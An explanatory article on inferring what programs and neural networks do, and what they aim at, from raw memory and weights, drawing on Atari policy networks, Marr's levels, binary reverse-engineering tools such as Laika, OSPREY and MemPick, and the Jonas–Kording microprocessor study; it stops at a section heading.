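# Inferring Goals from Machine State and Neural Network Weights

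## The task and the terms it needs

Inferring goals from machine state means working out what a computer program or neural network is for when the main evidence is the numbers inside it. Most of this work happens in software reverse engineering and mechanistic interpretability. Reverse engineers reconstruct how a program operates from its compiled file or from a copy of the memory it was using. Interpretability researchers try to do the same for neural networks, whose numbers are set by training rather than by a programmer. In both fields, an analyst can often obtain the exact value of every number in the system and still not know what the system does, let alone what it is trying to achieve.

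The Atari 2600, a home games console from 1977, provides a simple example. Its memory, the set of numbered storage locations that a running program reads and changes, holds 128 bytes, each a whole number from 0 to 255. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced a system for running Atari games under program control, notes that these 1,024 bits have to hold the complete state of a game, including positions, timers and health. (A few cartridges added memory of their own.) Suppose an analyst receives the 128 numbers from one instant of one game and has to say which game it is and what the player is trying to do. The analyst has a complete record of the state, but knowing that byte 99 is 75 isn't enough to identify the game or the player's goal.

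A second version of the case replaces the memory with a network that plays the game. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) trained four of these, one each for Breakout, Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Freeway. Each is a policy network, which takes in a situation (here the 128 bytes) and outputs an action (here one of 18 joystick moves). Between input and output are two layers of 64 units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The network has 128 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 18 weights and 146 biases, or 13,586 numbers in all, loosely called "the weights". Training sets these numbers, which then stay fixed. The activations are the values the units produce for one input, so they change with every frame of the game. Kundu used reinforcement learning, in which a network acts and receives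 a reward, such as the game score, and training adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

All four networks have the same shape, so the shape reveals only that the game is an Atari game. Kundu was following up an experiment in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), which gave the language model GPT-6 Astra only a network's printed weights and asked what the network was trained to do. Kundu put the question to Claude Opus 5.5. For Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, Claude picked out the bytes with unusually large weights and recognised 99 and 101 as the ball's coordinates. It found these bytes from the weights, but recalled what they stored from published maps of Atari memory. On Ms. Pac-Man, Claude again found the bytes that stood out, but it remembered no map that fitted them and named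 the wrong game in all seven attempts.

### Four levels of description

An analyst can describe such a system at four levels. The lowest is raw values, such as the 75 in byte 99. The second is variables or concepts, such as the ball's horizontal position, which byte 99 stores. In a network, the nearest equivalent of a variable is a feature, a property that the network represents in its activations. The third level is the algorithm, a set of steps that turns variables into an output, such as "move the paddle to where the ball will land". The highest is the goal, an outcome that the system selects its actions to bring about, such as clearing the wall. The evidence needed to show that a system has a goal is disputed.

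An analyst can understand a program correctly at one level without understanding it at the next. For example, a chess program's memory image (a copy of its raw bytes) contains a run of 64 numbers between 0 and 12. An analyst could copy them out perfectly without recognizing them as a board, with 0 for an empty square and one number for each kind of white or black piece. An analyst who recognizes the board still doesn't know how the program chooses a move. Even after working out that the program looks several turns ahead, scores the positions it could reach and heads for the highest score, the analyst doesn't know its goal, because that depends on how it scores positions. If the sign of the score were reversed, the same board and search would give a program that tries to lose, which a designer might well want in an opponent for small children.

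A thermostat has a different gap, between its algorithm and its goal. Its memory might hold 19 for the measured temperature, 21 for the setting and 1 for a heater that is on, and its whole algorithm might be to heat whenever the measured temperature is below the setting. Neither the memory nor the algorithm distinguishes a device that keeps a bedroom comfortable from one that keeps a piano in tune. One could say that its goal is just to hold the room at 21 degrees, or that only the people who installed it have a goal.

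This kind of gap also appears in experiments. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a network trained on Whac-A-Mole, a game of hitting moles as they pop out of holes. After a short training run, the network used only six of the nine holes. Astra read the weights and identified exactly those six, but called the game a treasure hunt.

### Marr's levels

This way of separating levels owes most to David Marr, who studied vision at MIT. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, also counted four levels, though he divided them differently: basic components such as transistors and neurons, mechanisms such as adders and memories, the algorithm, and the theory of the overall computation. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies. Mathematicians can define it without saying how to compute it. The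 choice of algorithm then depends on whether the available hardware is fast digital memory and adders or a laser and photographic plates. Marr thought the levels were "only loosely related", and that the theory of the overall computation was both the most neglected and the most important.

By the time of his 1982 book *Vision*, Marr had reduced the four levels to the three people now cite: computational, algorithmic and implementation. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg et al., 2024) explains them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register does addition. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal numerals and carry digits, or binary. At the implementation level, it could be made of gears or silicon.

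Raw values clearly belong to Marr's implementation level. Variables and algorithms share his middle level, which covers both representations and the steps that operate on them. Separating them is useful here because finding the variables is so much of the work. Goals fit his top level, the computational level, least well. *Towards a Computational Model of Reality* quotes Marr's question for that level, which begins "What is the goal of the computation, why is it appropriate". A cash register has a goal in that sense, adding up prices, but it doesn't choose among actions in order to reach some total. So "this network plays Freeway" could correctly answer Marr's question without being a claim about what the network is pursuing.

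The people who train a network already know part of the top level, because they write the training objective. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, point out that this makes the objective one of the few things about a network that people understand well. People can even use it to predict odd behaviour. A language model trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, and GPT-4, asked to count letters, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, a less common number. But the objective describes only what training rewarded, and the network may have learned something else that scored just as well. An analyst who receives only the weights also doesn't have the objective.

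He and colleagues want each study to state which level its main claim is about. For example, a study could claim that a model can complete grammatical sentences, that it first finds the subject and then works out whether the subject is singular, or that particular neurons encode whether the subject is singular. Each of these claims is about a different level. In their view, most interpretability work has been about implementation, and some has started on algorithms.

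### Probes and interventions

Much of the evidence for claims about variables comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used probes to test how well networks that see only the screen capture the state of a game. They used annotated listings of the games' machine instructions to label 308 variables across 22 games, including those for the ball in Pong and the room number in Montezuma's Revenge. They then trained linear probes, each on 35,000 frames, to predict those variables.

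If such a probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, the analyst needs an intervention, which means deliberately changing an internal value and watching the output. If the analyst alters the activations that seem to carry the ball's position, and the paddle then heads for a place where the ball isn't, the network was relying on those activations. The same method works on console memory, where the analyst can write a new number into byte 99 and see whether the ball jumps.

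### Networks as compiled programs

Programmers write source code, a text with named variables and functions, and a tool called a compiler turns it into a compiled binary, a file of instructions for the processor. Most of the names disappear on the way. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), argued that a trained network resembles such a binary quite closely, and gave a table of correspondences:

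| Ordinary computer programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters (weights and biases) |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state, or memory | Activations of a layer |
| Variable, or memory location | Neuron, or feature direction |

The argument behind the table is that a policy network has too many possible inputs for anyone to list what it does on each. The Atari's memory can be in 2^1024 different states, roughly a 1 followed by 308 zeros. Reverse engineers have the same problem with programs and get around it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. The network's 13,586 numbers are also a finite description, and could be used the same way if someone can make sense of them.

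Olah argues that understanding the weights depends on the last row of the table. A line like y = x + 5 means nothing until the reader knows what x and y are, and a reverse engineer has to divide memory into variables before asking what each one stands for. Likewise, a weight only specifies how strongly one activation affects another. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah gave an example from an image-recognition network. The grid of weights between two neurons is hard to interpret on its own. Once researchers know that the first neuron responds to a dog's head facing right and the second to a head joined to a neck, they can see that the weights check whether the head is on the correct side of the neck.

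The same talk gives the biggest reason to doubt the analogy. Programmers turn a plan into source code and then into a binary, but training goes straight from an objective to parameters, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Whoever wrote Breakout chose a byte for the ball, so an analyst who identifies that byte has recovered a fact, and can sometimes check it against the original source code. Interpretability researchers have to construct the readable version themselves and have no original to compare it to.

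Compilers also follow conventions, while training has very few. There are standard ways to store text, pass values to a function or lay out an image. Even on the Atari, which had little memory, programmers often used bits in groups of four or eight, according to *The Arcade Learning Environment*. In a network, even the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Kundu shuffled the units in each hidden layer, along with their weights, and the outputs changed by less than 0.00001 on 4,096 random inputs. Olah sees something like the byte in the activation function, the fixed curve applied at each unit, because it makes a network more likely to give a feature its own neuron. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

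Experiments are much easier to run on a network than on a binary. Anyone who has the weights can run the network on any input, record every intermediate value, change one and run it again, which takes very little compute for a small network. A binary may depend on a remote server or a particular chip, and its makers may have encrypted parts of it to prevent inspection. Easy experiments don't remove the problem of 2^1024 states, but they do make it easy to rule out a wrong hypothesis.

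### What reverse engineers say about method

*Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* contains interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's notes on a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. Yona said that analysts are usually looking for one function in a file of megabytes or hundreds of megabytes. They rarely try to turn the whole program back into source code, which Nanda had assumed was the job and Yona called a massive waste of time. Yona runs the program on many inputs, forms educated guesses about what it is doing, and then extracts the few bits of data that would distinguish between those guesses. Experts think in abstractions and leave the details until late, instead of tracing every value from place to place as beginners do.

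In one of Yona's examples, an analyst studying a program that loads compressed images finds a large block of code full of floating-point multiplication (arithmetic on fractional numbers), which is rare elsewhere in a typical program. If the code that handles incoming images calls this block, the block is very likely the decompression routine. The call alone would be weak evidence, but it becomes strong when combined with the unusual arithmetic and prior knowledge of how image software works. Yona also distinguishes static analysis, which is reading the code without running it, from dynamic analysis, which is watching it run in a debugger. For neural networks, the equivalents are studying weights and studying activations.

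Not all of this carries over to neural networks. Yona advises asking how the programmer would have implemented the behaviour, but no programmer chose how a trained network implements its behaviour. Software also represents its inputs in standard, easily recognised ways, whereas finding the representations in a network takes a lot of effort, which the notes call a "big disanalogy".

Florian Magin, who had spent three years on automated reverse engineering at a research institute, thought that Yona's account left out the tools. He argued that the manual work is feasible only because a few decades of engineering have automated so much of the work that comes before it. Programs such as IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja start with an automatic analysis that can take hours on a large binary. They trace which instructions can follow which, track how data moves between them, and produce something close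 to readable C code, all before the expert makes a first educated guess. Another reverse engineer doubted that this automation had needed decades, since computer scientists have always described programs as graphs. Magin replied that good tools save time by building the graphs, and that IDA's makers could charge whatever they liked until Ghidra and Binary Ninja came out.

Magin expected the later stages of these tools to be the most useful for networks. In those stages, the software looks for tangled low-level operations that it can replace with one meaningful block, for instance recognising a dozen optimised instructions as "copy this string". Compilers make this easier by usually keeping a routine in one place and calling it from elsewhere, but Magin did not expect networks to be organised this way. The closest example Magin could give was the induction head, a component of language models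 that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

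## Recovering variables and data structures from memory

The automatic analysis that Magin credited with making reverse engineering practical has to undo the compiler's work, which it can only partly do. In source code, a programmer can define a record with fields such as a name, a date and a price, and refer to each field by name. Zhang, Ye and colleagues explain in *OSPREY* that the compiler turns every variable and field into a bare location, which the program reaches by computing an address. The program loses most of the names, as well as its types, which specify whether a location holds a whole number, a fraction, text or a pointer (the address of another location). The compiled program also has no markers showing where one field or record ends and the next begins.

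### Reading a fragment byte by byte

The table below shows two stretches of an invented program's memory in hexadecimal, where two digits stand for one byte. The machine stores the lowest-value byte of a number first, so 2A 00 00 00 is 42.

| Address | Bytes | As a whole number | As something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 41 6E 6E 00 | 7,237,185 | the text "Ann" |
| 2004 | 20 20 00 00 | 8,224 | a pointer to address 2020, or two spaces |
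| 2008 | 2A 00 00 00 | 42 | the text "*" |
| 200C | 00 00 80 3F | 1,065,353,216 | the fraction 1.0 |
| 2020 | 42 6F 62 00 | 6,451,010 | the text "Bob" |
| 2024 | 00 00 00 00 | 0 | a pointer to nothing, or empty text |
| 2028 | 1F 00 00 00 | 31 | nothing printable |
| 202C | 00 00 00 40 | 1,073,741,824 | the fraction 2.0 |

The first three bytes are the standard codes for A, n and n, and C programs end text with a zero byte. "Ann" is therefore a much better reading than 7,237,185, although the number is still possible. The next four bytes have three reasonable readings. The best evidence for a pointer is that another short name begins at address 2020, followed by another small number and another round fraction. If 2020 is a pointer, the zeros at 2024 are probably one too, since programs commonly use zero to mean there is no next record.

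The boundaries are also uncertain. The 42 could be one four-byte number, a two-byte 42 followed by a two-byte zero, or a single byte with three bytes of padding. At 200C, the only reason to read the value as 1.0 rather than 1,065,353,216 is that programs store 1.0 more often. An analyst who accepts the most likely reading of every line ends up with two linked records, each with a name, an integer and a floating-point number.

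### Grouping the objects in a snapshot

Cozzie, Stratton and colleagues automated this kind of reading in 2008 with a tool called Laika, described in *Digging For Data Structures*. Laika takes only a memory image and outputs a list of objects sorted into classes. It can do this because a program's memory consists largely of many copies of a few templates.

Laika first labels each machine word (four bytes on the machine above) as an address, a zero, a string or other data. Ann's record would become string, address, data, data, and Bob's would become string, zero, data, data. Next, it looks for the places that pointers lead to and treats each one as the likely start of an object, which can extend no further than the start of the next. Then it searches for the classes and objects that make this product as large as possible:

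P(memory | classes, objects) × P(objects | classes) × P(classes)

The first factor is high when the words in each object match what its class predicts for those positions. The second is 0 if any two objects overlap and 1 otherwise. The third gets smaller with every extra class, so a new class has to improve the fit enough to outweigh that penalty. Laika can't try every arrangement, so it moves objects between classes one step at a time. As the classes settle, it also considers which class each pointer leads to. This matters because only 30% of the objects in the test programs contained a pointer, and the rest had to be classified almost entirely by what pointed to them.

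On seven programs, two objects that Laika put in the same class had the same type 68% of the time on average, and two objects of the same type ended up in the same class 65% of the time. Both figures are necessary because a tool could get a perfect score on the first by giving every object its own class. When Cozzie and colleagues supplied the position and size of each object, the averages rose to 80% and 70%. From the memory image alone, Laika scored 87% and 100% for a program with 215 objects, but about 50% on both measures for one with almost 21,000. The task was hard partly because, on average, less than half of the heap (the memory a program requests as it runs) was in active use, and the rest was padding and leftover data.

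Laika typically errs by merging two types or splitting one. In a binary tree, for example, nodes in the middle have two pointers and nodes at the ends have two zeros. With ten nodes, the penalty for an extra class keeps them all in one class, but with a hundred, Laika is likely to report two types. It could split Ann and Bob in the same way.

These classes were still good enough to identify programs. Cozzie and colleagues ran Laika on two memory images at once and measured how often it put objects from both in the same class. They used this to detect three botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and made no errors on the held-out samples, though there were only a few dozen. Laika could get many classes wrong and still succeed, because it tended to make the same mistakes on both images. This method can identify which program an image came from without understanding any of its variables, but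 it needs an image of a known program for comparison.

### Watching the program run

An analyst who can run the program gets much better evidence. *Automatic Reverse Engineering of Data Structures from Binary Execution*, by Lin, Zhang and Xu, presents REWARDS, a tool that relies on programs constantly calling functions whose inputs and outputs are publicly documented. REWARDS starts from these calls and follows the data forwards and backwards. If a program gets its process number from the operating system and copies it to some location, that location holds a process number. If the program later passes two addresses to the standard function for copying text, both must point to text, and any location it copied those addresses from must also hold the address of text.

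In a small demonstration, the source code declared a record with a process number and 16 bytes for text. REWARDS recovered a process number, 12 bytes of text and 4 unused bytes. The program had only stored "hello world", which takes 12 bytes including the zero at the end.

Lin and colleagues also tried REWARDS on a memory image from a web server. The image contains the bytes 0A 00 00 0B, which could be read as the whole number 184,549,386. REWARDS identified them as an internet address, 10.0.0.11, which belonged to the computer that had connected to the server. The same address appeared elsewhere as text, and REWARDS labelled that correctly too, because it came from a library function that converts addresses to text. But REWARDS labelled the server's own address, 10.0.0.4, only as text, because it had arrived inside the connecting computer's request and the program never passed it to a function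 that would have shown that it was an address.

On ten Linux utilities, REWARDS gave the right type to 97% of structures on the stack, where functions keep their temporary variables. It was also right for over 85% of global variables, which last as long as the program runs, and for every heap structure. These figures cover only data that the programs used during the test runs. Most errors occurred either because the program never used a record's own starting address, so REWARDS flattened several records into one long run of fields, or because the compiler gave the same location to different variables in different branches of a function. Monitoring also slowed the programs by a factor of thousands or more.

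Slowinska, Stancescu and Bos (*Howard*, 2011) objected that most of a program's data never reaches a system call or a well-known library function. Their tool infers data structures from how a program accesses memory. If a program takes the address 2000, adds 8 and reads four bytes, then 2000 is probably the start of a record with a four-byte field at position 8. If a loop moves through memory in equal steps, it is probably going through an array, a row of items of the same type. To make these inferences, Howard runs the program in an emulator and tracks which address each new address was calculated from.

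Functions that copy or clear memory are the main complication, because they go through it four bytes at a time regardless of what it holds. If Howard relied on these accesses, every record would look like an array of four-byte numbers. So when one loop moves through memory in steps of 4 bytes and another crosses the same memory in steps of 12, Howard uses the 12-byte step, which is more likely to reflect the data.

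Slowinska and colleagues tested five programs and concluded that Howard had correctly identified practically all of the memory that the programs used during the test runs. The unused share can be large. For wget, which downloads files, the test runs reached only 51% of the functions and 56% of the variables. Howard also missed arrays if the program accessed fewer than four elements in a loop, and it flattened records inside other records. It could still mistake a record for an array if all the fields were four bytes long and the program had cleared them together.

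In a demonstration on wget, Slowinska and colleagues inspected a record that contained the number 3 and a pointer to a block with room for exactly three internet addresses. Howard had found the fields, but the researchers themselves made what they called an educated guess that the 3 was the number of addresses.

### Combining hints that disagree

Any of these hints can mislead. Zhang and colleagues show this with a simplified function from gzip, a compression program. The source code has a record of two eight-byte numbers and a pointer to either this record or a copy of it on the heap. The compiled program copies all 16 bytes at once. IDA has a built-in rule that the instructions involved move a single large fractional value, so it reports a location that sometimes holds two numbers and sometimes one. Ghidra reports two unrelated variables and a pointer to an array of four four-byte numbers.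 Zhang and colleagues say Howard would describe the heap copy correctly but treat the original as two separate variables.

Their own tool, OSPREY, needs only the binary. It samples many paths through the program and simulates each of them, recording which instructions touch which locations, what the program copies where, and where the pointers lead. In the gzip example, three hints suggest that the two regions have the same type:

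- The program copies one region to the other.
- One pointer can lead to either of them.
- The same two instructions read the corresponding numbers in both.

OSPREY then assigns probabilities to the possible descriptions of each location, such as a single variable, a field of a record or part of an array. Each hint raises or lowers some of these probabilities, and OSPREY solves for all of them together, so evidence about one location affects connected locations. In the example, three weak hints outweighed the misleading 16-byte copy, and OSPREY gave a probability of 0.7 to a record and 0.3 to two separate numbers. It also inferred with 90% confidence that the pointer led to a record.

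Zhang and colleagues tested the tools on 101 standard Linux utilities. They measured precision, the share of reported variables that were correct, and recall, the share of real variables each tool recovered.

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OSPREY | 90% | 89% |
| Ghidra | 70% | 77% |
| IDA | 67% | 76% |
| Angr | 33% | 59% |

The difference was larger for arrays, records and pointers to records, of which OSPREY recovered 74%, while Ghidra and IDA each recovered less than 28%. The test was fairly strict, since a pointer counted as correct only if the record it pointed to had the right layout, but it covered only the functions that OSPREY's simulation had reached. Zhang and colleagues set the strength of the hints by hand, at 0.8 for a hint in favour and 0.2 for one against, but moderate changes to these values moved the overall score by less than two percentage points. Having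 many hints mattered more. On lighttpd, a web server that keeps many records on the heap, OSPREY recovered 84% of the complex variables, compared to 5.5% for Ghidra and 6.8% for IDA.

### Recognizing lists and trees

Even a perfect description of each record doesn't show how the records fit together. Ann's record links to Bob's, so the two could be the start of a list or one branch of a tree. *MemPick* (Haller, Slowinska and Bos) identifies the structure by tracking how the links change as the program runs. The tool logs every block of heap memory the program requests and every pointer the program stores there. It treats objects as the same type if the same instructions handle them, and ignores links between objects of different types.

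MemPick then examines snapshots of memory from only the longest 1% of the gaps between changes, because a program that is rearranging a tree may briefly break its shape. In each snapshot, it counts the links into and out of every object. In a list, every object except the first and last has one link in and one out. In a binary tree, every object except the top one has one link in, and none has more than two out. MemPick accepts a shape only if it fits every snapshot. For trees, it also compares the heights of the branches. In an AVL tree, which is kept tightly balanced, the two branches below any point differ in height by at most one, while a red-black tree allows one branch to be up to twice as high as the other.

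Haller and colleagues tested MemPick on 55 implementations of lists and trees from 16 libraries, and it got two wrong. Across ten applications, including the browser Chromium and the compiler Clang, it made three errors in identifying a structure's type. Two involved structures made of other structures. A list whose items are themselves lists has the same shape as a tree if all the objects have the same type. The third involved a list in Chromium from which the program had removed some items without clearing their old links.

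MemPick also had trouble with small trees. Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, had 95 separate instances of one red-black tree, and MemPick got 47 of them wrong. Every tree behind this kind of error had seven nodes or fewer, which is too few to tell one type of balance from another.

The shape also can't show whether or how the contents are ordered. MemPick can't distinguish a binary search tree, which keeps smaller values on one side and larger values on the other, from any other binary tree. In Pachi, a program that plays Go, MemPick correctly found a tree whose nodes could have many branches, but the shape alone doesn't show whether Pachi uses that tree to compare possible moves.

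### When the pointers no longer lead anywhere

Investigators often have only fragments of a program that has already stopped. Operating systems don't usually wipe a program's memory when it exits. In *DIMSUM*, Lin, Rhee and colleagues used a computer with 512 megabytes of memory and found pages (blocks of memory, typically 4,096 bytes each) from Firefox that were intact up to 50 minutes after the browser exited. But the system's record of which page belonged at which address usually lasts only a few seconds, and without it investigators can't follow pointers.

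DIMSUM, the tool they built, has an advantage over Laika because the analyst supplies the layout of the record to look for. It outputs a ranked list of places where such a record may be. It also uses the part of each pointer that survives, the last three hexadecimal digits, which give the position within a page. Ann's pointer to 2020 therefore means that a record was once 32 bytes into some page, and DIMSUM checks whether any available page has a suitable record at that position.

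It combines the clues using probabilities, much as OSPREY does. Lin and colleagues explain the arithmetic with a simplified login record that contains two adjacent pointers. Suppose a record always has both pointers, and the first location is 90% likely to hold a pointer. There are eight combinations, since the record and each pointer can be present or absent. The three with a record but not both pointers are impossible, so they get a weight of 0. The one with a record and both pointers gets 0.9. Of the four without a record, the two with a first pointer get 0.9 each and the two without one get 0.1 each. The probability of a record is therefore 0.9 divided by the total weight of 2.9, or 0.31. It rises to about 0.7 if the second location is also 90% likely to hold a pointer and two adjacent pointers indicate a login record with 80% confidence.

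Lin and colleagues tested DIMSUM against two other methods by searching for login records, browser cookies, address books and contact lists on Linux. On average, 19% of DIMSUM's reports were false, and it missed 5.4% of the real records. The share of false reports drops to 8% if we exclude two searches of pages that contained no real records, where any report had to be false. A method that only looked for characteristic values missed almost nothing, but 65.5% of its reports were false. For the third method, which followed pointers as far as it could, 38.5% were false. DIMSUM still had difficulty with Chromium's cookies, reporting 45 when the full set of pages contained 25.

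### Working code and correct names

Reverse engineers want this information largely to improve decompilation, which turns a binary back into something like source code. Zhang and colleagues gave OSPREY's results to IDA's decompiler and looked at one function from lighttpd. On its own, IDA printed a condition that tested four bytes at a distance of 100 from some address. With OSPREY's results, the condition tested a record field named `dat_field_74`, which is `sockets_disabled` in the original source code.

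The improved version has the right structure and could behave correctly in every detail, but the reader can't tell from it what the condition is for. Slowinska and colleagues likewise say that Howard can't produce the correct names "out of thin air".

An analyst can ask a language model to suggest a name based on the surrounding code. An engineer can check that the resulting code works by compiling it, running it on the same inputs as the original and comparing the outputs. This doesn't show whether the names describe the right purpose, because the compiler throws the names away. If a model called the field `sockets_enabled`, the opposite of its real meaning, the code would still compile to the same instructions and pass every test.

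Comparing the suggestions with the programmer's own names is a better check, but it requires the source code. A correct name also isn't always inferred. The source code of lighttpd is public, so a model could remember a field from it, just as Claude remembered what the Breakout bytes stored. An unpublished program would be a fairer test.

### From structure to purpose

In *Towards Automatic Inference of Kernel Object Semantics from Binary Code*, Zeng and Lin tried to infer purpose more directly. They studied the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which other programs use through a few hundred documented system calls. Their tool, ARGOS, runs a large set of test programs and records which of these calls create, read, change or destroy each type of object in the kernel's memory.

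The analyst then applies rules about what the calls do. For example, the kernel must create its main record of a running program when it handles the call that starts the program, and must read that record when a program asks for its own process number. Zeng and Lin found two types of object that fitted this description, the main record and a smaller record for the process number. They could tell the two apart because the main record pointed to the smaller one.

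They used ten such rules to correctly identify 11 types of object in each of two versions of Linux, out of 105 types that ARGOS observed in one and 125 in the other. They chose which types to look for and wrote the rules by hand from general knowledge of how such kernels work. So the result supports the idea that an analyst can infer an object's purpose from its use when they already understand the calls and have a good idea of what should be there. It doesn't show how well the method would work on an object nobody expected.

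Most programs provide less evidence than a kernel with documented calls. In the invented fragment, an analyst could establish beyond reasonable doubt that Ann's record contains 42 and 1.0, that Bob's contains 31 and 2.0, and that the two records form a list. Ann and Bob could be patients with their ages and doses, or tenants with their flat numbers and the months of rent they owe. If they are patients, the program might keep the list so that nurses give the right dose or so that the clinic sends the right bill, and the bytes could be the same in both cases.

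## Tests on game consoles, where the right answer is known

Nobody can check a guess about what Ann and Bob's records are for, because the program is invented. To test a method, researchers need a system that somebody already understands. Old game consoles suit this well because engineers can explain every part of the processor, the memory is tiny, and anyone who has played Donkey Kong knows what the player is trying to do.

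Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor almost identical to the one in the Atari 2600. Many neuroscientists believe they mainly lack data, but data on this chip were plentiful. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches it computes with. A simulator based on this wiring runs the original games and gives the state of every transistor at every moment.

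Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody could play the games because the simulator was too slow and had no joystick, so the recordings only cover the games starting up.

The right answer is how the processor works, as taught to electrical engineering students. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. These include the registers, which hold one byte each, and the arithmetic logic unit, which adds and subtracts. The arithmetic logic unit contains adders built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. A good analysis would recover at least part of this hierarchy.

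### What the standard methods found

To analyse the wiring, Jonas and Kording used an algorithm from their 2014 paper *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, which sorts neurons into types by how they connect. They ran it on the part of the chip that contains three registers, and it found groups that a computer architect would recognise. One group stores bits, two mostly turn 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s, and another controls when the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. This is probably the study's most encouraging result. But the groups don't show how an instruction uses the registers, and the researchers chose that region because they already knew what was in it.

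Next, they disabled every transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more transistor than the chip has.)

Each of the 186 transistors is necessary for exactly one game. The logic of many brain studies would make some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", a label Jonas and Kording suggested only to show how misleading it would be. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as part of an addition, for whatever program is running. Suppose one of them matters only for a certain instruction, and Donkey Kong uses this instruction while starting up but the other two games don't. Disabling the transistor would then stop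 only Donkey Kong. If the researchers had included a fourth game that used the same instruction, the transistor would have been in another row of the table. Similarly, a transistor in the bottom row could be essential a minute into the game.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, discuss this experiment as a test of the common assumption that removing every part one at a time will eventually reveal what each part causes. They point out that the parts of a connected system aren't independent. Damage to one part can change activity in distant parts that aren't directly connected to it, so even removing every part in turn can mislead.

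Jonas and Kording also tried tuning curves, which plot how often a neuron fires against some property of what the animal sees. They counted each switch from off to on as a firing, and compared the rate with the brightness of the pixel that the console had just drawn. In Space Invaders, a few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. But the transistors' functions are known, and none of the five they plotted had any direct connection to brightness. The relationship probably appeared because the picture and the running code both change as the game moves between stages.

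"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" examined correlations among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs looked nearly independent, but a model that treated all 64 as independent was badly wrong about how often many of them would switch together. Brain recordings show the same pattern, and neuroscientists often hope it will tell them how neurons interact. On the chip, the pattern came from parts that interact in very simple ways, and it did not reveal what those parts were doing together. The average activity of whole regions looked like brain waves, with rhythms that differed from place to place, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation.

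In a Granger causality test, signal X counts as a cause of signal Y if X's past improves a forecast of Y that already uses Y's own past. Jonas and Kording applied the test to the average activity of five regions. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, and that the decoder affects the status bits. But it also showed a link in Donkey Kong between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and it missed the accumulator's obvious influence on the registers in Pitfall. Even a correct map of influences between five regions would be much too coarse to reveal an adder.

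The last analysis was dimensionality reduction, which describes the activity of all 3,510 transistors as mixtures of a few underlying signals. Jonas and Kording used six, because that gave the most interpretable result, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six matched phases of the clock that synchronises the chip, and another matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. The method found real variables, but the researchers needed the list of known signals to recognise them. Every program also uses the clock and the read-write signal, so finding them explains little about how the chip processes information.

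### Replies to the study

Some neuroscientists thought it unfair to compare the chip to a brain. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute, quoted in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains respond variably to the same situation, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves constantly. Jonas and Kording had accepted that the chip and the brain are very different, but most of the differences they listed should make the chip easier to study. The chip is deterministic and has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and experimenters can do anything they like to the chip. Jonas and Kording saw little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

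Sejnowski's other objection, which matters more for inferring goals, is that a processor can run any program, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". The rules of Donkey Kong are on the cartridge and the state of the game is in memory, so a perfect description of the 6502 would be the same for all three games. A trained policy network is more like the brain, because its weights determine which game it can play. The study therefore tested whether these methods can recover a machine's organisation, and it couldn't have recovered a goal from the chip alone.

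Another criticism is that three whole games make a poor experiment. Jonas and Kording agreed that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, or if they had controlled exactly what code it ran. They used games because neuroscientists usually can't isolate one computation in an animal. But neuroscientists can design better tasks than these games. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes an experiment by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues, who moved stripes beneath a larval zebrafish to imitate a current and recorded thousands of its neurons as it tried to hold its position by swimming.

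*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the study had too little theory, because the analysts had no prior account of which structures do which jobs. Jonas and Kording said much the same. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. Yona's advice to start from an educated guess is similar. The results are good evidence against collecting everything and hoping that a general-purpose method will find the structure, but not against methods that start from a hypothesis.

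### Later attempts on chips

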